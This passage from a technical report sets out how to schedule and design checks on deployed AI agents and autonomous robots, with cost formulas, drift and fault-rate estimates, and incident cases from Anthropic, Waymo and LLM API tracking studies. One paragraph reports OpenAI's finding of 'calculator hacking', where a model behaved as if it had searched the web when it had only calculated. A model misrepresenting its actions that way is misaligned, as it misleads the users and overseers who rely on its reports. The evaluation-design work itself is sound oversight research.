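Zhang and Esposito set D at 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change in the index around any release. Their q is 0.086 squared, or about 0.0074, and the P inferred from their forecasts is about 0.003. The useful life is (0.040 − 0.003)/0.0074, or 5 weeks. This figure is uncertain because 14 batches give only a rough estimate of the drift rate. The 95% range for the weekly movement is 0.041 to 0.180, so the useful life could be anywhere from 1 to 21 weeks.

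Five weeks is too long to rely on one estimate. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the chance that the agent's true level is more than 0.20 away from the last estimate is by then nearly one in three. To keep that chance to 5%, the uncertainty must be about half as large, and on the same figures it reaches that size after only one week.

The formula can also give a negative answer, which means the reading was already too imprecise when the operator took it. For example, the robots' P is 4.5 squared points after a single check of 200 crossings. If the operator cares about a change of 2 points, D² is 4, which is less than P. A larger sample would help, but checking more often with the same small sample would help only as the readings accumulate.

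These figures come from one agent at one firm, and the agent's movement did not fit the model well. When Zhang and Esposito also excluded the jump in late May, the estimate of unexplained weekly movement fell to zero, with an upper limit of 0.151. The index moved in a few steps and stayed fairly level in between. An April reading was still accurate in mid-May but wrong by June, whereas under the formula it would have become slightly less reliable each week.

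For steps like these, it is more natural to count how many occur. One unexplained step in about 19 weeks gives a rate, λ, of roughly 0.05 a week, but a single event is compatible with rates from one step every three or four weeks to one in more than ten years. Five months of careful measurement showed that the agent changed between releases but did not establish how often it would do so again.

### Changes that nobody announced

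Studies that track many systems at once can give better estimates of how often steps occur. Researchers showed in 2023 that the models behind ChatGPT had changed within months, and others have since automated the tracking. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) followed 189 endpoints, each an address at which a provider serves a particular model. They sent each one the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. They found 37 large shifts that looked like unannounced changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

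The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked four providers about earlier shifts. Two did not reply. The other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected lasting changes at eight, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because this study used a different test and mostly cheap endpoints. One of the changes also appeared in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January, the company had begun redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice the size. A customer who watched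 only the model's name would have missed the change.

Both rates count changes in output, whether harmful or not. They also depend on which company hosts the model. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, repeatedly sent a fixed set of prompts to several hosts of the same model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every new set of answers from DeepInfra differed enough to count as a change, while none from Moonshot, which made the model, did. The following month their system flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

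Detailed accounts by operators show how hard it is for them to find such changes in their own systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes faults in the servers that run the company's Claude models. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August, one of which put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers.

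Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not reveal the problem. Users complained from early August, but their complaints at first looked like normal variation. The company began investigating in late August and corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the error began. A spot check of 100 random requests in early August would have had a 45% chance of including no misrouted ones. Even if it had included one, the answer might have looked fine, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The average rate of misrouting was also a misleading measure of the harm, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there for the rest of the conversation.

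In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described another case, in which the company's programming agent changed while the underlying models did not. On 26 March, engineers released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by staff, and the bug was not fixed until 10 April. On 16 April, after weeks of testing had shown no harm, engineers added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and they removed the instruction on 20 April. Pinning the model's version would not have protected an operator against either change.

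Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its stop arm was still out. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses. The release changed how they predicted the movements of other road users, and as a result they sometimes calculated that they were blocking the school bus and should move on.

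The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and traced the cause. They updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its change log would have listed the release, but Waymo had not expected the release to affect how the vehicles behaved around school buses.

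FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reported that the Austin school district had reviewed the cameras on its buses and found 20 illegal passings since the first week of classes in August. That count starts before the release reached most of the fleet, so some of the passings may have had other causes.

More incidents followed the repair. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one on 12 January 2026. The car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus. A drift rate for the driving software alone would leave out this kind of failure, so an operator should measure the whole service, including the people who assist the cars.

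### Starting without a history

An operator that has not run a series of checks may still be able to build one from past recordings. The delivery company has a year of recordings, and a reviewer could score 200 crossings from each of 14 past fortnights. If the reviewer sees the recordings in random order with the dates hidden, a gradual change in the reviewer's standards will not look like a trend in the robots' behaviour. Zhang and Esposito's reviewers scored each batch as it came in, so Zhang and Esposito had to assume that the reviewers' standards had not shifted together.

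For a truly new system, the operator should repeat the check several times in the opening week to learn how noisy it is, and then check often. Short intervals limit the damage while the drift rate is unknown and reveal the rate sooner. Weekly checks over a quarter give twelve differences between successive readings, while a single quarterly check gives none.

Meanwhile, the operator can use a rate from the most similar system available, preferably one with the same supplier, host and pattern of updates. For a rented language model, 0.86 changes a year means one about every 60 weeks. An operator whose service depends on three such models should expect a change about every 20 weeks if the models change independently. A cautious planner who knows nothing about the host would start from the higher rates of 2.2 or 2.4 a year. For gradual drift, Zhang and Esposito's upper limit of 0.180 a week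 is safer to use than their central estimate, but it applies only to a score measured in similar units.

The operator's own results should then gradually replace the borrowed rate. One simple way to do this is to treat the borrowed rate as if the operator had seen one change in 60 weeks. After 26 more weeks with no change, the estimate becomes one in 86 weeks. If the checks find one change in those 26 weeks, the estimate becomes two in 86 weeks, or one in 43. This assumes that the checks would have found any change that occurred.

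A short record without faults is weak evidence that faults are rare. If no fault appears in T weeks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the fault rate is about 3/T per week. Twelve weeks without a fault are therefore compatible with an average of one fault every four weeks, and a year without a fault is compatible with one every 17 weeks. A larger fleet adds evidence only about faults that arise separately in each robot. Fifty robots running for a year provide fifty robot-years of evidence about scratched lenses, but only one year of evidence about their shared software, because a bad update reaches all of them at the same time.

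The operator can lengthen the interval in steps as this upper limit falls. It should return to the starting interval when it changes its supplier, its host or its way of releasing updates, because the rate was estimated under the old arrangement. This applies if it moves the robots' language model to a new host, even after a year with no detected changes, given how differently DeepInfra and Moonshot served the same Kimi K2.

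## Setting the interval between checks

The robots' operator can use an estimate of the fault rate to work out how often to check them. The cheapest interval balances the cost of checking against the cost of undetected faults, but it is too long for some kinds of harm.

### Sudden faults

Let C be the cost of one check, λ the average number of harmful faults that arrive each week, and L the weekly loss from one fault until somebody finds it. Suppose a check costs the operator $20,000 in staff, course hire and lost deliveries, and harmful faults arrive at a rate of 0.02 a week, or about one a year. A typical fault spoils 500 of the week's 7,000 deliveries at a cost of $200 each, so L is $100,000. Suppose, for now, that a check finds every fault present and the operator repairs them immediately.

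Checking every h weeks costs C/h a week. A fault is equally likely to arrive at any time between two checks, so on average it runs for half the interval and costs Lh/2. With λ faults arriving each week, the total is

weekly cost = C/h + λLh/2

| Interval | Checks, per week | Undetected faults, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $20,000 | $1,000 | $21,000 |
| 2 weeks | $10,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 |
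| 4.5 weeks | $4,444 | $4,500 | $8,944 |
| 9 weeks | $2,222 | $9,000 | $11,222 |
| 13 weeks | $1,538 | $13,000 | $14,538 |

The total is lowest where lengthening the interval slightly would save as much on checks as it adds in losses, which happens when C/h² = λL/2. Solving for h gives

h = √(2C/(λL))

and the lowest weekly cost is √(2CλL). For the robots, the best interval is √20, or about 4.5 weeks, and the lowest cost is $8,944 a week.

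At the best interval, the operator spends as much on checks as it loses to undetected faults. An operator with good records can quickly test its interval by comparing the two amounts. If checks cost three times as much as undetected faults, the operator is checking too often.

Because of the square root, the best interval changes slowly. It halves only when faults become four times as frequent or four times as costly. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, points out that the classical rule for how often a business should reorder stock has the same form. In that rule, the cost of placing an order replaces C, and the cost of holding stock replaces L.

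The chapter's own model differs slightly, because its equipment either works or has failed, so a second fault adds nothing to the loss. Its exact equation for the cost up to the first detection is

e^(λh) − (1 + λh) = λC/L

which gives 4.4 weeks for the robots. The equation for the average cost per week over many repairs gives 4.6 weeks if the repairs themselves cost nothing. The difference is too small to matter, and a plain monthly check costs only a few dollars a week more than the optimum.

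Operators that can't easily put a price on a week of faulty behaviour, such as some military units, can count lost time instead. The chapter shows that the same equations, with L set to 1 and the duration of a check in place of C, give the schedule that keeps equipment available for the largest share of the time. If a check takes the robots off the streets for half a day and faults arrive every 350 days on average, the best interval is √(2 × 0.5 × 350), or about 19 days. This method counts a faulty fleet as out of service, which overstates the lost time if most of its deliveries still arrive.

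### Earlier work on factories and stored equipment

Choosing an interval by cost is a much older idea than autonomous systems. In 1956 the statistician Acheson Duncan applied it to control charts, on which factory inspectors plot the average measurement of a few items at regular intervals. If a point falls outside the chart's limits, they search for a fault in the process. Duncan's model covers the sample size, the width of the limits and the time between samples together. *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts* (Goel, Jain and Wu, 1968) gave an explicit equation for the interval in that model. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986), used the model to link the best interval to the current rate of disturbances, so that inspectors would know when to change the interval.

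Barlow, Hunter and Proschan studied equipment whose failure only a check can reveal. Their 1963 model became the best known in the field, according to Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*. It has the same two costs as the robots' calculation, a price for each check and a loss for each unit of undetected time, but the fault rate can change with age. If f is the probability density of the failure time and F the probability that the equipment has failed by a given time, the best check times T₁, T₂ and so on satisfy

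next gap = [F(Tₖ) − F(Tₖ₋₁)]/f(Tₖ) − C/L

Evenly spaced checks are best when the fault rate is constant, but if the rate rises with age, the best intervals get shorter over time. *Inspection Policies* gives the example of a unit whose fault rate rises in proportion to its age. The first check comes after 206 units of time, the second 102 units later, and the fourteenth 47 units after the thirteenth.

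Finding this schedule takes trial and error, because each gap depends on the one before it and the planner has to guess the first. Keller proposed a simpler method that treats checks as a continuous flow whose density varies over time. In practice, the planner puts the current fault rate into the square-root formula. If wear on the robots' lenses raised the rate of harmful faults from 0.02 to 0.08 a week, the interval would fall from 4.5 weeks to 2.2.

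Such shortcuts add little to the cost. Kaio and Osaki compared three of them, including their own version of Keller's method, with the optimal schedule for one ageing system. The shortcuts put the first check between 114 and 131 units of time after the start, compared with 123 for the optimal schedule. Even so, the most expensive of the three cost only 0.5% more than the optimum.

### Checks that miss faults or raise false alarms

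If a check has sensitivity s, the first check after a fault comes h/2 weeks later on average, but it may miss the fault. If each check has an independent chance s of finding it, the operator needs 1/s checks on average, so it waits a further 1/s − 1 intervals. The mean time undetected is therefore

h/2 + h(1/s − 1) = h(1/s − 1/2)

Ho (2023), in *Shewhart control chart*, a set of lecture notes on monitoring factory processes, gives the same expression for the average time between a shift in a process and the signal. The best interval becomes

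h = √(C/(λL(1/s − 1/2)))

At s = 0.5, a fault runs for one and a half intervals on average, three times as long as with a perfect check. The robots' best interval falls from 4.5 weeks to 2.6, and the lowest cost rises from $8,944 a week to about $15,500. An operator that wrongly assumed its checks were perfect and kept the 4.5-week interval would pay about $17,900 a week.

On the same figures, the operator could pay up to $60,000 for a check that found every fault, three times the price of the one that finds half, and be no worse off. It should therefore get a price for a more thorough check before deciding to run a weak one more often. The value of s depends on test design, but the calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the test course has no dusk scene, checking more often won't help find a fault that appears only at dusk.

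Kaio and Osaki also show that when checks are imperfect and the fault rate is constant, the first interval should be longer than the later ones. This is because they assume the system is sound when it enters service, whereas after an imperfect check it may still contain a missed fault. In their example, where checks miss one fault in ten and never raise false alarms, the first interval is 15.1 units of time and the later ones are 13.4. But a new autonomous system may have faults from the first day, so its operator has no good reason to delay the first check.

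If a check on a sound system raises a false alarm with probability α, and each investigation costs F, the expected cost of a check is C + αF. *An approximate economically optimal inspection interval for production processes* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2008) derives a formula that covers missed faults, false alarms and production runs of limited length. For long runs in which repairing a fault is worth far more than an investigation costs, it reduces to the formula above with C + αF in place of C. Suppose one in ten of the robots' checks raises a false alarm, and each costs $15,000 to investigate. The cost of a check rises to $21,500, the best interval at s = 0.5 lengthens slightly to 2.7 weeks, and the weekly cost rises by less than $600.

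False alarms matter more as checks become more frequent. In Ho's example, a standard chart produces a false alarm about every 370 hours with hourly samples and every 185 hours with half-hourly samples. An operator who moves from monthly to hourly checks without changing the alarm threshold would have about 730 times as many false alarms.

### When continuous testing costs less

Continuous testing has no interval to optimise, but it has costs of its own. Let K be its weekly running cost, A the weekly cost of its false alarms, and d the average delay, in weeks, before it leads to the discovery of a fault. If spot checks are perfect, continuous testing is cheaper only if

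K + A + λLd < √(2CλL)

For the robots, the right-hand side is $8,944 a week. Suppose continuous testing finds faults after one day on average and raises two false alarms a week, each costing $1,000 to investigate. The delay in finding faults costs $286 a week and the false alarms cost $2,000, so the running cost has to stay below about $6,660 a week, or roughly $350,000 a year.

The delay has to include the time taken to discover faults that the continuous tests can't find. If the robots' simulator misses one in five harmful faults, such as a badly scratched lens, and complaints take ten weeks to reveal them, those faults cost $4,000 a week. Continuous testing would then be cheaper than spot checks only if its running cost stayed below about $2,700 a week. If the operator's spot checks have a sensitivity of only 0.5, they cost about $15,500 a week, and a simulator that misses none of these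 faults would be cheaper at any running cost up to about $13,200 a week.

Continuous testing also becomes more attractive as faults become more frequent. If λ quadruples to 0.08, the cost of perfect spot checks doubles to about $17,900 a week. The simulator's running cost need not change, and the cost of its delay rises by only about $860.

The operator can trade some of the simulator's costs for others. *Minimum-Cost Checking Using Imperfect Information* models an observer who receives a noisy measurement at every time step and must then decide whether a change has occurred. A false alarm has a fixed cost, and a late alarm has a cost proportional to the delay. A stricter threshold for raising the alarm reduces A but increases d, so a fair comparison with spot checks should use the threshold that minimizes the total cost.

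Neither approach is always cheaper. *Economic control chart policies for monitoring variables* compares the costs of ordinary control charts and CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations until they become noticeable. For some combinations of costs and fault rates, regular searches were cheaper than either chart.

Both kinds of testing also have to be cheaper than waiting for symptoms to reveal the fault. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* studies systems that fail some time before they show symptoms, so either a check or the symptoms can reveal the failure. Suppose complaints reveal the robots' faults after m weeks on average, with the same chance of discovery each week. Perfect checks then pay for themselves only if λLm² is greater than C, so m must exceed 3.2 weeks for the robots. If complaints reveal faults after two weeks on average, waiting costs $4,000 a week,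 and no schedule of $20,000 checks can bring the total cost below that.

Scheduled checks are therefore most valuable for silent faults. To avoid underestimating m, however, the operator has to count the time until staff recognise the fault, not just until the first complaint. Complaints can arrive for weeks before anyone investigates, as they did with Anthropic's routing error.

### Gradual drift

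Gradual drift makes the operator's estimate of the system's performance less accurate each week, rather than producing a single fault that a check could find. The operator makes worse decisions as a result. Zhang and Esposito assume that the weekly loss from these decisions is κ times the squared error of the estimate, so an error of 0.1 standard deviations causes a loss of 0.01κ a week.

With a drift rate of q, the variance of the estimate grows from P just after a check to P + qh just before the next one, so it averages P + qh/2. If a batch of reviewed recordings costs c, the weekly cost is

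c/h + κ(P + qh/2)

When sampling error is small compared with the drift over one interval, P hardly depends on h. The rest has the same form as the cost of sudden faults, with κq in place of λL, and the best interval is

h = √(2c/(κq))

Zhang and Esposito describe this as Duncan's logic applied to a process that drifts rather than jumps. They note that continuous evaluation is the limit as the drift rate becomes infinite or the price of a batch falls to zero. At ordinary rates and prices, some finite interval is cheapest.

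The best interval for Zara, micro1's AI interviewer, could not be calculated without knowing what errors cost the firm. But the formula can be solved for that cost, κ, using the current interval. The reviewers' pay, c, is about $3,600 for each fortnightly batch. With q = 0.0074 and h = 2 weeks, a fortnight is the best interval only if κ = 2c/(qh²), which is about $243,000.

The exact expression also allows for the way that sampling error depends on the interval. After many batches, the variance just after a check settles at

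P = [√((qh)² + 4qhR) − qh]/2

where R is the sampling variance of one batch. A longer interval raises P a little, which is a further reason to check more often, so a smaller κ is enough to justify a fortnight. With 186 recordings a batch, the average at micro1, it is about $227,000.

κ is hard to judge directly, so it helps to convert it into a loss per interview. If κ is $243,000, misjudging the agent by 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the largest change around any of its releases, costs about $9,700 a week. The firm ran roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, so the loss is between 11 and 30 cents an interview. A manager can say whether that is plausible. If the true loss were a quarter as large, the best interval would be four weeks.

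Zara's score moved in a few steps, whereas the formula describes steady drift, but the difference matters little for choosing an interval. If steps of size J arrive at a rate of λ a week, they add an average variance of q = λJ² each week. An unnoticed step causes a loss of L = κJ² a week. So κq equals λL, and the two formulas give the same interval. One unexplained step of 0.34 in about 19 weeks corresponds to a q of about 0.006, which at the same κ gives an interval of 2.2 weeks instead of two.

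### When the average cost is a poor guide

The square-root formula treats one disaster costing $10 million as equal to a hundred losses of $100,000. That may be reasonable for late parcels, but few people would accept it for injuries. The interval also shortens only slowly as losses rise. Nakagawa (1980), in *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, calculated intervals for checking an emergency generator that might turn out to be broken when the mains power fails. In one example, the generator lasts 2,000 hours on average and the power fails six times a year. Raising the cost of a broken generator from $150 to $350 shortened the best interval only from 439 hours to 330.

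Nakagawa therefore also calculated how long the interval can be if the probability that a generator is broken when somebody needs it must stay below a chosen limit. A planner can do the same for an autonomous system. If λ faults arrive each week and each lasts h/2 weeks, the probability that a fault is present at a random moment is about λh/2, as long as λh/2 is small. Engineers use the same quantity for industrial safety devices that stand idle until an emergency.

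At the cheapest interval of 4.5 weeks, the robots have an undetected fault 4.5% of the time. If the operator caps this share at 1%, the interval can be at most 2 × 0.01/0.02, or one week, and the weekly cost rises from $8,944 to $21,000. If the sensitivity s is 0.5, the condition becomes λh(1/s − 1/2) ≤ 0.01, and the operator has to check every 2.3 days at a cost of about $61,000 a week.

To choose the ceiling, the operator needs to know how often the dangerous situation arises. Suppose people step out in front of the robots at dusk ten times a week, and the fault makes the robots slow to give way. If the fault is present 4.5% of the time, about 23 people a year would step out in front of a faulty robot. Under the 1% ceiling, about five would. Not all of them would be injured, but the operator can now discuss a number of people instead of a percentage.

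A limit on exposure works in a similar way. The limit the operator considered earlier, 5,000 deliveries with an undetected fault, requires a check every five days. With perfect checks, this schedule costs about $28,700 a week, nearly $20,000 more than the cheapest one. For five days to be the cheapest interval, a faulty week would have to cost about $3.9 million, or $560 per delivery. The managers should reconsider the limit if they find that figure absurd, but they may well keep it if the fault could injure people.

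For faults that arise separately in each unit, the ceiling applies to the share of the fleet that is broken at any moment. *Procedure to Establish Inspection Intervals of Regularly Maintained In-Service Units* (Mengert, Davin and Weinstock, 1996) describes such a method, developed for the US Federal Railroad Administration. Maintenance staff divide the fleet into groups and inspect one group after another. When failures are rare, the share of units broken at any moment is about half the share that inspectors find broken. If quarterly inspections find badly scratched lenses on 12% of the robots, about 6% of the fleet has a badly scratched lens at any moment. Monthly inspections would reduce this to about 2%.

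Mengert and colleagues also add a margin for chance, so the operator can be, for instance, 95% confident of staying below the ceiling. Their formula works best for populations of at least 100 units in which inspectors find at least 1% broken, so a fleet of fifty robots is too small for it.

Inspecting the fleet in groups has another advantage when the units share software. If the operator tests five of the fifty robots every week, it checks each lens only once in ten weeks but tests the shared software every week. Testing five robots may reveal a software fault less reliably than testing all fifty at once, but the total number of robot tests is the same as if the operator tested the whole fleet every ten weeks.

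No feasible interval helps much if harm follows a fault within minutes. Suppose a braking fault injures someone ten minutes after it appears. Even a perfect check can prevent the injury only if it falls within those ten minutes. Daily checks would catch 0.7% of such faults in time, and hourly checks 17%. The operator has to prevent the fault, for example by testing each update before release and installing it on a few robots first, or use runtime assurance that stops the robot when the fault takes effect. Spot checks can still show whether the safeguard works.

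### Findings that nobody can act on

All the formulas so far include the benefit of the repair that follows a check in the check's value. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito prove that an evaluation has no value, however precise or frequent it is, if the repairs would be the same whatever it found. This is the case if the operator has no means of repair or has already set the repair schedule.

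They illustrate this with two possible faults, exactly one of which is real and causes a loss of 10. Each repair costs 1, and without an evaluation the firm can't tell which fault is real. If it can make only one repair, it has to guess, and its expected gain is 4. An evaluation that identifies the real fault raises the gain to 9, so the information is worth 5. A firm that can make two repairs would gain 8 by making both without an evaluation. The information is therefore worth only 1 to that firm, and nothing to a firm that can't make any repairs.

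Delays in repair also add to the robots' costs. If each repair takes r weeks after discovery, faults cost λL(h/2 + r) a week. The best interval stays the same because r doesn't depend on h, but the extra cost can exceed all the savings from better checking. A six-week repair time adds $12,000 a week. Cutting it to one week saves $10,000 a week, which is more than the operator would save with perfect continuous testing, even if that testing were free.

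micro1 received findings about every two weeks but changed its production agent only three times in five months. Zhang and Esposito suggest that the firm lacked repairs more than it lacked information, although bundling many changes into each release would produce the same pattern.

It is also unclear whether the findings led to the repairs. No entry in the change log cites an evaluation finding. Of 27 groups of code changes, 63% came within seven days of a reviewers' sign-off on a batch, against 67% expected by chance, but this test was too weak to rule out a link. An operator that wants to know whether its checks are worthwhile should record which finding prompted each change when the change is made.

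Before shortening the interval between checks, the operator should decide what it would do if a check failed. If it can change the robots only at quarterly releases, it can't act on a check halfway through the quarter, and one check shortly before each release decision is enough. Frequent checks are useful if the operator can respond sooner without new software, for example by returning to the previous version or stopping dusk deliveries the same afternoon.

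### How much wrong guesses matter

Planners rarely know λ or L well, but the cost curve is fairly flat around its lowest point. If the interval is x times the best one, the weekly cost is (x + 1/x)/2 times the minimum. The best interval depends on the square root of λL, so guessing λL wrong by a factor of two makes the interval wrong by a factor of only 1.4, which raises the cost by 6%. The table shows larger errors for an operator who believes λL is $2,000 a week and therefore checks every 4.5 weeks.

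| True value of λL | Best interval | Lowest weekly cost | Cost at 4.5 weeks | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 14.1 weeks | $2,828 | $4,919 | $2,091 |
| $500 | 8.9 weeks | $4,472 | $5,590 | $1,118 |
| $2,000 | 4.5 weeks | $8,944 | $8,944 | $0 |
| $8,000 | 2.2 weeks | $17,889 | $22,361 | $4,472 |
| $20,000 | 1.4 weeks | $28,284 | $49,193 | $20,909 |

An estimate that is off by a factor of four adds 25% to the cost, whether it is too high or too low, and one that is off by a factor of ten adds 74%. In dollars, however, underestimating is much worse. If faults are ten times as costly or frequent as the operator thinks, the extra cost is ten times what it would be if they were a tenth as costly or frequent. An operator in doubt should therefore choose the shorter interval.

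The approximation becomes unreliable when a check costs nearly as much as a repair is worth. In one of Deeb and Hryniewicz's examples, with a short production run, restoring the process was worth only twice the price of a check, and their approximate interval produced only a third of the possible gain. The robots are far from this case because an undetected fault that ran for a year would cost about 260 times as much as a check.

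Uncertainty about their fault rate is a bigger problem. If the operator's only evidence were one fault in 19 weeks, like Zara's single unexplained step, the range of plausible rates would be so wide that the best interval could be anywhere from about one week to 17. Checking every 4.5 weeks would cost about twice the minimum at either end of that range, but the extra cost would be about $36,000 a week at the highest plausible fault rate and only $2,400 a week at the lowest.

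*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers a cautious schedule for when the probability of failure is unknown, one that minimizes the worst possible expected cost. In the simple model here, cost always rises with λ, so this means using the highest plausible fault rate, and the robots' operator would start with weekly checks. These checks cost $20,000 a week, so the operator has good reason to collect enough evidence to rule out the highest rates.

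## Designing a check that would reveal a change

The interval formulas take a check's sensitivity, s, as given. In practice, the operator largely determines s by deciding how many missions to examine and how to choose them. Sensitivity also depends on whether the robots behave the same way during a check as on other days.

### How many missions to examine

Suppose drift makes the robots fail on one mission in 500. A check of n missions includes at least one failure with probability

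1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

A check of 100 missions has only an 18% chance of including a failure, and a check needs about 1,500 missions to reach 95%. With monthly checks of 100 missions, the fault would persist for about five months on average before a check included a failure.

More common faults need much smaller checks. The fault in the interval calculations spoiled 500 of the week's 7,000 deliveries, or one in 14, so a random sample of 41 deliveries has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The operator therefore has to choose the smallest failure rate it wants to detect before setting a sample size. It should also allow for failures that reviewers overlook. If they recognise only 80% of failures, the check needs about 1,900 missions instead of 1,500.

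The same arithmetic can be used to interpret a clean result. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result. This 95% upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 3% after a hundred clean missions and about 10% after thirty clean encounters on the test course, so "no failures found" means little without the number of trials.

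The rule assumes that the missions are independent. Twenty deliveries by one robot on one rainy day share a lens, a district and the weather. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, they provide about as much information as seven independent deliveries, and 1,500 missions drawn in such groups are equivalent to about 520 independent ones. It's better to sample a few missions from each of many robots and days.

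A single failure reveals a change only if the robots never used to fail in that way. Usually they did, and the operator has to compare two rates. The usual error rates are a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of missions needed on each side is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

By this calculation, telling a failure rate of 2% from one of 1% takes about 2,300 missions before the change and 2,300 after it. The fleet makes that many deliveries in little more than two days, so the main constraint is the cost of reviewing them. micro1 paid its reviewers about $19 for each recorded interview, and at that price 2,300 recordings would cost roughly $45,000.

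The operator can reduce this number. It needs only about 1,000 new recordings if it already knows the old rate precisely from a year of scored ones. It can also stop early when the answer is clear, if its thresholds account for repeated looks at the data. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has released a tool for such tests that keeps running where uncertainty is high and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

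Recording a measurement instead of a pass or a fail is often the most effective way to reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the robots stop one metre from a pedestrian on average, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and a gap below half a metre counts as a failure. If drift shortens the average gap by 10 centimetres, failures rise from 0.6% to 2.3%. Detecting this by counting failures takes about 800 encounters before the drift and 800 after, while comparing the average gaps takes 63 before and 63 after. The calculation assumes that all the gaps shrink by the same amount. If the robots keep their usual distance from most people but stop detecting children, the average will hardly change.

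| Change the operator wants to detect | Missions or encounters needed |
|---|---|
| New fault on 1 mission in 14 | 41 |
| New fault on 1 mission in 500 | 1,500 |
| New fault on 1 mission in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Failure rate rises from 1% to 5% | 280 before and 280 after |
| Failure rate rises from 1% to 2% | 2,300 before and 2,300 after |
| Average gap shrinks by 10 cm | 63 before and 63 after |

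### Failures too rare to count

No spot check can include 300,000 real deliveries, and some systems have to meet far stricter limits. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of military systems that contain explosives or similar materials. The military fields them only after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 3 million to 30 million trials without a failure. Engineers instead argue from all the evidence they have. Near misses, simulation and pooled fleet data can supply some of that evidence, but each depends on an assumption.

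Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. Suppose the robots injure someone once in every 100,000 deliveries, the rate considered earlier, and come within 20 centimetres of a moving person once in every 1,000. Detecting a doubling of the injury rate by counting injuries would take about six and a half years of deliveries before the change and as long again after it, while detecting a doubling of near misses would take 24 days before and 24 days after.

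Using near misses to track injuries assumes that the two rise and fall together. An update could make the robots give pedestrians more room but stop them recognising wheelchairs, so near misses might fall while injuries rose. The count also has to come from a source independent of the robot's own perception, such as a separate distance sensor or a human reviewer, because a robot won't log a near miss with a person it fails to detect.

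Simulation can cheaply produce hundreds of thousands of encounters, but this relies on the simulator reproducing whatever causes the failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how wrong such an assumption can be. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and, after the model's release, compared the predicted rates with the real ones.

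Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the two environments had matched exactly, their largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The robots' operator can look for similar errors by replaying recorded street encounters in its simulator and comparing the simulated outcomes with the real ones.

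Even a large simulation can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

Pooling data from several fleets shortens the wait. If twenty cities use the same robots at the same rate, together they make 300,000 deliveries in 15 days, while one city would need 300 days. Using the pooled figure means assuming that the fleets run the same software on similar streets and that their operators count failures in the same way. Shared software helps because a fault in it can show up in any of the fleets, but Sparrow and colleagues warn that the machines may also all fail in the same way at the same time.

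An update partly resets these counts, since deliveries made with the old software are weaker evidence about the new version. A single fleet updated monthly makes about 30,000 deliveries between updates. Even if none of them injures anyone, the operator can rule out only injury rates above one in 10,000.

### What to put in the check

A check made up only of last year's test scenes can show whether the robots still handle those scenes, but not how often they fail on today's streets. A random sample of deliveries shows this, but the mix of deliveries changes from month to month. A good check therefore includes both, along with some new scenes and extra cases from dangerous conditions.

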